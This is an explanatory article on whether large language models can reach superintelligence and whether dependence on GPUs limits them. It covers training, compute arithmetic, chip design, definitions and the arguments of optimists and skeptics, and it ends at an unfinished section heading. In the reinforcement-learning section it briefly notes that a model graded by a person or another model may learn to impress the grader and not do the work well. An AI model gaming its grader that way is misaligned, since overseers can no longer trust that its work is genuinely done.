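# Can large language models lead to superintelligence, and does dependence on GPUs limit them?

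## Language models, the chips that train them, and what superintelligence means

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on LLMs. Companies train and run these models on graphics processing units (GPUs) or closely related chips, and a handful of factories make almost all of these chips. Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Several of the companies say they are working toward it.

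Researchers disagree about whether LLMs can lead to superintelligence. They disagree partly about whether predicting text, done well enough and then built upon, yields everything that intelligence needs. They also disagree about whether dependence on GPUs limits how far LLMs can go or is an inefficiency that engineers will eventually remove. The two questions are hard to separate because model designers favor methods that run fast on the chips they have, and chip designers build for the methods already in use.

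### How a language model works

A neural network consists of a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed series of arithmetic steps that combines them with an input to produce an output. In an LLM, the input is a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the output is a probability for every token that could come next. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the training procedure. The parameters start at random values. The model takes in a sequence from a large body of text and assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. A formula called the loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the real text. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how to adjust each parameter to make the real text more probable. Developers repeat this process over trillions of tokens in a stage called pretraining.

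*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.25 after "I really like", its penalty for that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, or about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.69. The average penalty over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity, and lower is better.

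With logarithms to base 2, the same quantity is the number of bits a compression program would need to store the token if it could use the model's predictions. A token with a predicted probability of 0.25 takes two bits. A better predictor is therefore also a better compressor. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most of modern AI as a set of methods for harnessing a compressor trained on a very large amount of data.

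Almost all LLMs use the transformer architecture, which stacks attention layers, in which each position in the text draws information from earlier positions, and feed-forward layers, which transform each position separately. During training the full text is already available, so a transformer can compute its predictions for every position at the same time. Earlier recurrent networks had to process a text one token after another. When a transformer generates new text, it also has to work one token at a time, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

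A pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions or finish tasks. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning (RL). This stage is called post-training. In RL the model produces many attempts at a problem, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes the successful ones more probable. RL works best where a program can do the scoring, as with a numerical answer in mathematics or software that has to pass tests. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge.

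RL also made long reasoning practical. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) describes the output of a single pass through the network as a snap answer, which works poorly for hard mathematics or programming. To do better on such problems, the model uses a chain of thought. It writes out intermediate steps, takes that text as input for another pass, and repeats this until it settles on an answer or reaches a limit on thinking time. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki dates OpenAI's confidence in this method to mid-2023, when an internal project named RLSlow produced the first results suggesting that the company could scale up the training of reasoning models.

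"Scaling LLMs" can therefore mean at least two things: larger pretraining runs, or more RL and longer chains of thought. The two haven't advanced at the same rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same pretraining loss in OpenAI's published figures. On that reading, nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work done after pretraining.

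### What surrounds the model, and whether it is still an LLM

The leading systems of December 2026 contain more than the network. A layer of ordinary software, the harness, reads the model's output, carries out any commands in it and returns the results as new input. This lets the model search the web, run code or operate a graphical interface. In mathematics, the harness may include a proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. With a checker, a model can be useful without being reliable. If only one in a thousand of its attempted proofs is correct, the model is close to useless alone but very useful with a checker that reliably rejects the other 999.

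One instance of a model can also divide a job and hand the parts to other instances, called subagents. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, quotes a review by the developer Theo Browne, who tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Browne found that on long tasks the model could bring in many subagents and manage them pretty well. But two hours into building a video game level, it stopped to ask him which of two internally generated file names a subagent should use, which no outsider could have known.

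The answer to the whole question depends partly on whether "LLM" means the network alone or also includes its tools, checkers and copies. A critic can be right that a next-token predictor cannot guarantee a correct proof, even if a defender can point to a system that routinely produces correct proofs by pairing the network with a checker. It is sensible to use "LLM" for a network that learned by next-token prediction, usually with RL afterward, and "LLM system" for the network together with these additions.

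The network design is also changing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers several times before producing each token. Such a model still predicts tokens, so it is an LLM by the convention above. But any argument that depends on an ordinary transformer's fixed number of steps per token would need rechecking for a looped one.

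### What a GPU does well

A conventional processor has a few powerful cores that execute varied instructions quickly. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers at once. GPUs were originally designed for graphics, which requires computing the colors of millions of pixels by the same rule. Neural networks need similar work. Most of the computation in a transformer is matrix multiplication, in which two grids of numbers are multiplied to produce a third. Each entry in the result is a sum of products that can be computed independently of the other entries.

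The online textbook *How to Scale Your Model* stresses that matrix multiplication has the further advantage of reusing data heavily. Multiplying two N by N grids of numbers takes on the order of N³ operations on only N² numbers, so the chip can use each number about N times once it has fetched it from memory. Very few algorithms reuse data this much, and most others leave the arithmetic units idle while data arrives.

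Memory still matters a great deal, so the chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A worked problem in *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the same textbook, illustrates the constraint with a model of 200 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 400 gigabytes, spread over 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Each chip holds 12.5 gigabytes of the parameters and can read about 1.2 trillion bytes per second from its HBM, so reading all the parameters once takes around 10 milliseconds. The model must do this for every token it generates, which limits a single user to about 100 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic is. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users at once, so that each reading produces a token for every user.

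CUDA is the software platform that Nvidia, the dominant maker of GPUs for AI, provides for programming its chips. It includes libraries of optimized routines for operations such as matrix multiplication. Most researchers never write CUDA code because they work in frameworks such as PyTorch, which call these routines for them. A rival chip needs equivalents of all the routines before those researchers can switch to it without noticing a difference.

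### How a TPU differs

Google designed its tensor processing unit (TPU) for neural networks from the start. Its core is a systolic array, a grid of 128 by 128 small units, or 256 by 256 in the v6e version. Each unit multiplies, adds and passes the result to its neighbor, so data crosses the grid without returning to memory between steps. This is efficient, but *TPU Deep Dive* explains that a systolic array can handle only operations whose data moves in a fixed pattern, such as matrix multiplication.

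This rigidity makes some models run inefficiently. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* gives the example of gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. One of the model's internal dimensions is 64, but the TPU's grid is 256 wide, so the chip fills the remaining space with zeros and uses time and power multiplying them. Google Cloud says that even with custom code, gpt-oss-120B doesn't perform as well on TPUs as on GPUs, and it recommends testing TPUs on models with dimensions of 128 or 256. The company has a commercial interest in TPUs, but the mismatch follows directly from the two sizes.

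The other large difference is how the chips are wired together. *How to Think About TPUs* describes groups of up to 256 Nvidia H100 GPUs in which any chip can reach any other in one hop. A TPU links directly only to its four or six nearest neighbors, so messages may need several hops. But this wiring is much cheaper, and because the number of links per chip stays constant as the group grows, Google could build groups of 8,960 TPU v5p chips.

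For most purposes, though, GPUs and TPUs are the same kind of chip. Nvidia's GPUs have contained dedicated matrix units for years, and both designs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Accelerator is the general term for any chip built around the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, including Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend.

### How much computation a training run takes

The unit of training computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A standard estimate for pretraining is

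C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. "Active" matters because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token. The 6 comes from counting. To make a prediction, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Backpropagation costs about twice as much again, since it has to work out the effect on the loss both of the parameters and of the values flowing between layers. That adds 4. The estimate leaves out some of the cost of attention, which grows with the length of the text, and all of the later RL.

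For a model with 200 billion active parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens of text, C is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer has 20,000 chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, together they deliver 8 × 10¹⁸ per second. The run then takes 3 million seconds, or about 35 days, compared with about 1,900 years on a single chip.

*How to Think About TPUs* lists a peak speed of 9.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the TPU v6e, so a v6e that delivered 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second would be running at about 43% of its peak. Engineers call this share model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. The rest is lost to waiting for memory or other chips, and to padding of the kind Google Cloud describes. At half the utilization, the same run would take 70 days, or would need 40,000 chips to finish in the original time. Faster chips, more chips, higher utilization and longer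 training can substitute for one another to some degree, so a limit on one restricts training only when the others can't make up for it.

### What would count as superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most widely used definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), describing it as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". IEEE's *hyper intelligence* notes that the phrase "virtually all" separates such an intellect from systems that outperform people in a limited set of tasks. Chess programs have been far stronger than any human for about two decades, but nobody calls them superintelligent. A machine that proved theorems better than every living mathematician would also fall short if it couldn't plan a laboratory's work or negotiate. The word "virtually" allows for domains where good human performance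 can't be beaten, such as noughts and crosses, where correct play ends in a draw.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. Envisioning's glossary entry *Superintelligence* describes AGI as human-level performance across diverse challenges, so a machine could reach it without being better than a capable person at anything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets a higher bar for superintelligence than Bostrom did. It describes AI that can surpass humans at all cognitive tasks, so a system that fell short of this on a single task would not qualify. Bostrom's definition is the more practical test, though it doesn't specify how much better than humans "greatly" means.

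Recent US government usage has made the term less clear. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines the new term as anything already classed as AI under existing law, including any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations toward goals that people set. This definition would cover a spam filter, so a federal document that mentions Super Intelligence is not evidence that anyone has built what Bostrom described.

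### Two routes and three kinds of lock-in

LLMs could lead to superintelligence in two ways. The direct route is that an LLM system becomes superintelligent itself as developers scale it up. The indirect route is that LLMs do the research that produces a different system, which becomes superintelligent. A successful argument that LLMs have some permanent defect would rule out the direct route. It would rule out the indirect route only if the defect also prevented LLMs from doing good AI research, which is a much lower bar than superintelligence because it is a single field rather than virtually all of them. According to the summary of *An Alien Mind* in Mowshowitz (2026), Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, within a few years, based on internal OpenAI results that outsiders mostly can't inspect.

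People use "dependence on GPUs" for three different situations. One is vendor lock-in, which is dependence on Nvidia and CUDA. It concerns code more than mathematics. Jouppi, a lead designer of Google's TPUs, says in his slides that Google's choice of number format let models train on ordinary processors, GPUs and TPUs with the same results. Tuning carries over less easily, as the trouble with gpt-oss-120B shows.

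Chip-type lock-in is dependence on matrix accelerators with HBM as a class, whoever makes them. A laboratory that moves from Nvidia's GPUs to TPUs no longer depends on Nvidia but still depends on this type of chip. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind write on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, that this dependence sustains itself. Other kinds of hardware lack support because nobody uses them, and the lack of support keeps people from using them. Lead times reinforce the dependence. *How to Scale Your Model* notes that chip designers must often bet on what algorithms will look like two or three years ahead, and the safest bet is that they'll look like today's.

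Supply-chain lock-in is dependence on the few firms that can make advanced chips and memory. Nvidia and Google compete for customers, but both rely on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture their processors, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all HBM. A radically new chip could remove the need for CUDA and matrix arithmetic, but its designer might still have to compete for manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

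There are four main views in this debate. Optimists think language models can reach superintelligence, or build a system that does, through better prediction, reinforcement learning and teams of agents working together. Skeptics reply that language models lack something essential to intelligence that scaling won't provide. Others argue that GPUs are near their physical limits, so progress that depends on them must soon slow, though critics of this view think there are still large efficiency gains to be made. The fourth view draws on computer scientist Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery". It holds that transformers won partly because they suited GPUs, and that better methods may have lost because there were no suitable chips to run them.

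## The case that language models can reach superintelligence

The case for LLMs starts with the training task. Proponents argue that a network can't predict text well without modeling whatever produced it, and that the task still rewards improvement after the network reaches human level. Reinforcement learning then lets the network learn from its own attempts, without human examples to copy. Proponents also point out that LLMs now do things critics said they never would. Some of these arguments are weaker than others, and people who accept all of them still disagree about whether scaling is enough.

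### Predicting text by modeling its source

Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress on training better compressors is the key to understanding the course of AI. A good compressor has to find the regularities in its data. In *tufazip* (2026), Tommy He describes a program that shrinks a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105 million. It uses a transformer with 163 million parameters, which even at one byte each would take up more space than the compressed file, so the program doesn't store them. It starts from a small pretrained network of about 4 million bytes and keeps learning from the text as it compresses it. The decompressor repeats the same learning in the same order and arrives at the same parameters. Because the network has to predict each passage before learning from it, memorizing helps only with passages that recur. The same is largely true of an LLM that goes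 through its training text once.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen built a theory of AI progress on this kind of reasoning in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The essay was a response to OpenAI's GPT-3, which was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. Gwern's explanation is that neural networks learn the easiest solution available. A network can store tens of thousands of memorized sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take, so early in training it memorizes. But there are a million ways to add two numbers below 1,000, and the internet contains a great many sums. A network that kept memorizing them would need ever more of its parameters and would still fail on every new sum, so learning to add eventually becomes the easier way to predict them.

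The scaling hypothesis extends this from arithmetic to everything else. It holds that intelligence comes from simple units and learning rules applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. Gwern was more guarded about GPT-3's design, calling it "not the whole picture, but a big part" of AGI.

The reasoning is sound for a perfect predictor, but no real model predicts perfectly. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an early reply to the enthusiasts, grants that flawless prediction would require understanding but objects that this doesn't show when scaling will get close enough to matter. Most tokens are easy to predict, so a model can lower its loss a long way by learning grammar, stock phrases and common facts. The tokens that depend on real insight may be a tiny share of the total.

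Pachocki answers by pointing to what happened as the loss fell. The losses are easier to interpret as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has left at each token. DoNews' *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026) puts the perplexity of GPT-3.5, which had a loss of about 0.99, at about 2.7, and that of a model with a loss of 0.76 at about 2.1. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), a detailed account of the essay, OpenAI had been trying its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year when, at a loss of around 0.76, they began to solve one after another. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, which is a perplexity of almost exactly 2.

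Nobody knows what those abilities will be. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two claims that people often treat as one. The claim that error falls as a power law when computation grows is testable, because it makes numerical predictions. The claim that new cognitive abilities emerge as error falls isn't testable, in their view, because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. OpenAI's curve doesn't solve this problem. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A falling loss is therefore a good reason to expect better models, but a much weaker reason to expect them to reach superintelligence.

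### Why human authors don't set a ceiling

Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it, so training on human writing need not limit a model to the ability of the smartest person who wrote any of it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the example of a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". The page's author only had to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model given only "8633" has to factor it to predict what comes next. With large enough primes, no known method on an ordinary computer can do this in a reasonable time.

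Much ordinary writing is also harder to predict than to write. A scientist writing a paper copies the results from an experiment, while a model that predicts the results section has to anticipate how the experiment came out. A writer may spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict as it goes. Predicting human mistakes also takes skill, and an actress who can reproduce a person's errors at the right moments isn't as error-prone as that person. Yudkowsky says that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow", a phrase he borrows from Ilya Sutskever, Pachocki's predecessor as OpenAI's chief scientist.

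Yudkowsky's argument shows that a model at human level would still have something to gain from getting better at the task, but not that any particular model will get better. One commenter on his essay accepted the argument but still expected LLMs to be a dead end. Training allocates a network's limited capacity to whatever lowers the average loss most, and lists of factored numbers are too rare to matter much. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes a pretrained model as an approximation of its data. The detail of that approximation depends on the network's capacity and on how cleanly the training algorithm can separate signal from noise. If text is an incomplete record of the world, the model learns an approximation of that record, and how much of the world anyone can recover from it is an empirical question.

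The training task also doesn't determine what kind of thing the trained model is. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares LLMs with people, whose brains on one level predict the next piece of sensory data. Nobody says that a person planning a holiday is only predicting sensations. The comparison is a fair reply to the claim that LLMs "only" predict text, but it leaves open whether predicting text, in a transformer, produces the same range of abilities that evolution and experience produced in brains.

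### A model that outplayed its teachers

Chess allows a cleaner test, because players have ratings. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers of 50 million parameters on games from a collection of about a billion on the website lichess.org. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The training data listed the moves of each game, without the board, the rules or any information about the players' skill. The researchers measured each model's strength in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, but the model capped at 1500 didn't exceed its cap.

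The explanation begins with what such a model learns. If k players are equally represented in the data, the best possible predictor gives each move y in position x the average of the players' probabilities:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)]

A model that imitates the players faithfully, choosing its moves at random with these probabilities, scores the average of their scores, so in this setting it can't beat the best player.

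The improvement comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favors its most probable choice. At temperature τ, the usual procedure raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose three players each find the right move in some position 40% of the time, and each makes a different blunder the other 60%. Averaged over the three, the right move has a probability of 40% and each blunder has 20%. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the right move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 57% of the time, and at 0.1 more than 99% of the time. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, which the right move wins because their mistakes differ.

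Zhang and colleagues found that their models beat the caps only at low temperatures, as this account requires. When they lowered the temperature of the 1000-capped model from 1 to 0.001, Stockfish's estimate of its average chance of winning rose only from 37.8% to just under 40%. But the gain was much larger in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

The same arithmetic shows the method's limits. If all three players favor the same blunder, that blunder has a probability of 60%, and a low temperature makes the model play it every time. If no player considers the best move, voting can't find it. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why the third model failed. A player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes alone don't account for the gap between 1500 and 2000. In line with this, they measured less variety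 of moves in the data with the higher cap. They also state that their result is not evidence that a model can devise solutions that human experts can't.

Their mathematics also covers a case that probably matters more for language, in which each expert is good at one subject and guesses at random in the others. A low-temperature model can then match the best expert in every subject and so outperform each of them overall. An LLM that managed this across all of human writing would know more than any person alive, but it still wouldn't be superintelligent, since it would only equal the best specialist in each field. Outside their own fields, real experts also tend to share misconceptions rather than guess at random, and a low-temperature model would preserve those misconceptions.

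### Learning from a checker

To go further, a model needs better examples than people have written down. Reinforcement learning can supply them wherever a program can score the model's answers. People still have to state the problem and build the checker, but they don't need to know the solution. This approach had already worked in board games by 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games.

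An LLM can't learn from scratch as AlphaZero did, because almost every random string of tokens is worthless as a proof or a program, so it needs pretraining as a starting point. Suppose a pretrained model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand attempts on average. In a thousand attempts it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and training on that success makes the next one more likely. As the model gets better at these problems, it can start to solve harder ones. But if the initial success rate is one in a billion, a thousand attempts will almost certainly produce no success to train on. RL can therefore work without human solutions, but only if training on human text has already made the model fairly capable.

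Some developers now design their systems around this. Microsoft AI's (2026) report on its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 adopts the principle that capabilities "should be learned, not inherited", meaning the model shouldn't acquire them by copying a stronger model. The company built its RL method for steady gains over many thousands of training steps. It describes these gains as log-linear, so each equal gain takes a multiple of the training that the last one took. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that downloadable reasoning models with the same pretraining loss have improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models overall. That fits the pattern in OpenAI's own figures from 2023 to late 2025, although it is disputed how much of the gain is new ability rather than better use of old ability.

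This step needs checkable rewards, which are scarce outside mathematics and programming. Negotiation, military strategy and the choice of a research topic mostly lack them, or the results take years to arrive. Optimists can reply that skill learned on checkable problems carries over to the rest, or that developers will find ways to grade messier work. Developers are trying to do this. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with an OpenAI researcher, covers the shift from verifiable rewards to usefulness in real tasks. But when the grader is a person or another LLM, the grader's judgment becomes a new limit, and the model may learn to impress the grader instead of doing the work well. A system could become far better than people at everything a program can check and remain ordinary elsewhere. Whether that happens depends on how far its skills generalize, which neither the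 compression argument nor the mathematics of RL establishes.

### Limits that fell

Optimists also cite failed predictions about the limits of language models. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. He said that no text explains this. GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this the following year.

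*Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page in the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses another case. Chain-of-thought models now routinely carry out long chains of reasoning, though people used to say that LLMs think in a single pass and can't do this.

Developers overcame these two limits in different ways. GPT-4 was still a pretrained transformer with some further training, so LeCun's example mostly supports scaling, although the example was on the internet by then. The single-pass objection was correct about the networks of its day, and developers got around it by changing the method. Scaling up the older method alone might never have worked. The record therefore supports confidence in the field more than in any fixed design. This record is also biased, because people remember the predictions that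 failed and take less notice of weaknesses that have persisted through several generations of models.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says "It isn't clear" whether LLMs can reach superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss LLMs because LLMs are what currently works, and they think another approach may soon reach superintelligence if LLMs don't. Yudkowsky's argument that prediction doesn't limit LLMs to human ability is compatible with doubt about whether they will get far beyond it.

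### Who expects what

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, holds one of the strongest versions of the view. Huxiu reports that Wang declared that superintelligence was arriving after an Anthropic mathematician and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Wang reasons that the hardest intellectual problems in almost every other field are easier than that proof. In Wang's view, models still lack knowledge of particular fields, connections to the right tools and data, and the chance to run experiments. Wang also thinks models are already intelligent enough to automate all of AI research.

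Wang treats intellectual difficulty as a single scale, so that success at the top implies success everywhere below. But mathematics is also the subject where checkers work best, so a model's rank there may be weak evidence of its ability in fields without them. The items Wang lists as remaining are also substantial, since a biologist needs to know the field and be able to run experiments.

Pachocki writes, more tentatively, that a rapid series of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If LLMs made those advances, this would be the indirect route, and their successors might not look much like today's models.

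Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in interviews in 2025 that scaled-up versions of current systems would be at least a key component of AGI, but that reaching it would probably take one or two more major advances. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. His forecast has been fairly stable. In January 2025 he expected AGI in three to five years, which pointed to 2028 to 2030. The Free Press Journal (October 2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported that he now expects it within two to three years, which points to late 2028 or 2029.

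Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50% and offers 65% as a provisional figure, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). He uses the term for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. That is a much lower bar than deriving general relativity, so Legg's earlier date doesn't contradict Hassabis's forecast. Neither forecast is about superintelligence or requires the system to be an LLM.

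All four men work for companies that are spending enormous sums on AI, and the belief that AGI is near helps such companies attract investors and staff. This is a good reason to discount forecasts that rest on internal results outsiders can't examine. But it doesn't affect whether factoring a number is harder than multiplying two primes, or whether a vote among chess players removes their blunders. Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of the same reasoning even though they want governments to stop the companies, though they do have a book to sell. Some incentives also favor skepticism. LeCun has since left Meta to found a company that is developing an alternative to LLMs.

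## The case that language models lack something scale will not supply

On the Big Technology Podcast, LeCun ruled out reaching human-level AI by "just scaling up LLMs". This is a narrower claim than people often attribute to him, since it leaves room for an LLM as one part of a larger system. Two other researchers share his doubt for different reasons. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning, objects that LLMs learn from what people say rather than from the results of their own actions. Sutskever, who did as much as anyone to start the scaling of LLMs while at OpenAI, thinks they generalize far worse than people do. If any of the three is right, the direct route fails for LLMs in their present form. The indirect route requires only that LLMs do good AI research, and some of these objections barely apply to it.

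### Errors that compound

Since each token an LLM writes becomes input for the next, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere from which it can no longer be correct, and that this happens independently at every token. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, this gives 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, for n = 100 and about 0.004% for n = 1,000. Miranda (2026) shows in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of success halves about every 0.69/e tokens, or roughly 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 700 at 0.1%. Better training can lower e, but as long as e stays above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly be wrong. LeCun concluded that LLMs are "doomed" unless they stop generating text this way.

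The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. Miranda lists three: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that independence is a strong assumption (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*).

The assumption about recovery matters most. Suppose a model again goes off track with probability e = 0.01 at each token, but once off track has a probability r = 0.1 of recovering at each token. In the long run it is on track a fraction r/(e + r) of the time, which is 0.1/0.11, or 91%, whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or 100,000. Miranda proposes checking which of the two formulas better fits the performance of real models with a proof checker, but reports no data yet.

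Models recover from their errors at least some of the time. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* points out that writing out more reasoning can make a correct final answer more likely, which would be impossible if errors could only accumulate. Reasoning models also now routinely produce correct chains of thought of 10,000 tokens. With an error rate of 1% per token and no recovery, the probability of a correct chain that long would be about 2 in 10⁴⁴, so either their error rate per token is very small or most of their errors don't prevent a correct answer.

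Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, offer a different reply. They argue that only 5 to 10% of tokens are "key" tokens, where a mistake does real damage, and that the others are almost free of error. With k key tokens among n, their formula is

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Concentrating errors on a few key tokens doesn't by itself make a long text more likely to be correct. If 100 tokens have an average error rate of 1%, and all the errors fall on 10 key tokens, then each key token has an error rate of 10%. The chance of getting all 10 right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, slightly lower than the 37% chance when errors are spread evenly. The formula gives a better result for long texts only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues assume rather than measure. That assumption seems plausible for a long program full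 of routine code, but less so for a long proof, where every line can be a new decision.

A stronger reply is that an outside checker can catch mistakes the model doesn't notice. A model with a 37% chance of a correct answer has a 99% chance of producing at least one in ten independent attempts, and a reliable checker can pick it out. If the checker can test each of the 100 steps separately and the model gets three tries at each, the chance of finishing rises to 99.99%. These figures are upper limits, because models tend to repeat their mistakes and real attempts aren't fully independent.

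LeCun's argument about compounding error still holds mainly for actions that nobody can undo. A mistake rarely ruins the answer of a model that can write "that was wrong" and start again. But an agent that deletes the only copy of a file, or a robot that drops a glass, can't reverse what it did, and the original formula is about right for a long series of such actions. Most AI research consists of experiments that a researcher can run again, so compounding error is a weak objection to the indirect route.

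### How much of the world is in text

LeCun now puts more weight on the claim that text carries too little of the physical world. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He gave the arithmetic in earlier talks. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes per second, so the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes. Thirty trillion tokens of text at three bytes each also come to about 10¹⁴ bytes, but a person would need several hundred thousand years to read them.

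The comparison is weaker evidence against LLMs than it looks. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so a byte of visual data usually carries much less new information than a byte of text. People who are blind from birth receive only a small fraction of this data and reason as well as anyone else, so intelligence can't require it all. LeCun could answer that blind children still touch, push and drop things, which an LLM never does. His stronger point is that text leaves out certain kinds of information, because people seldom write down what everyone already knows, such as how a full cup behaves when tilted. His failed prediction about the object on the table suggests that text contains more of this knowledge than he assumed, though perhaps still not enough to guide hand movements.

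*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) measures how far text models and image models represent the same things as similar. For each of 1,024 images with accompanying text, the test compares the ten nearest neighbors in an image model with the ten nearest in a text model, and the score is the fraction they share. Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154, or about 1.5 neighbors in ten. A text network with only 109 million parameters scored 0.184. It was trained on the texts of 940 million web images, with two descriptions of the same scene treated as a matching pair.

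Those two models learned from different data, so a second comparison is more informative. On the same collection of texts, next-token prediction needed about 42 times as many samples as the matching method to reach the same score (900 million versus 21.6 million). Balestriero and LeCun conclude that next-token prediction is a very inefficient way to learn a representation that text and vision share. But they also find that LLMs agree better with vision as they get larger. Their result therefore shows that scaling is an inefficient way to get this agreement, but doesn't show that scaling can't supply it. Agreeing with an image model also doesn't make a model competent, since the small network that did better in the comparison can't write a program or plan a route.

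### World models and AMI Labs

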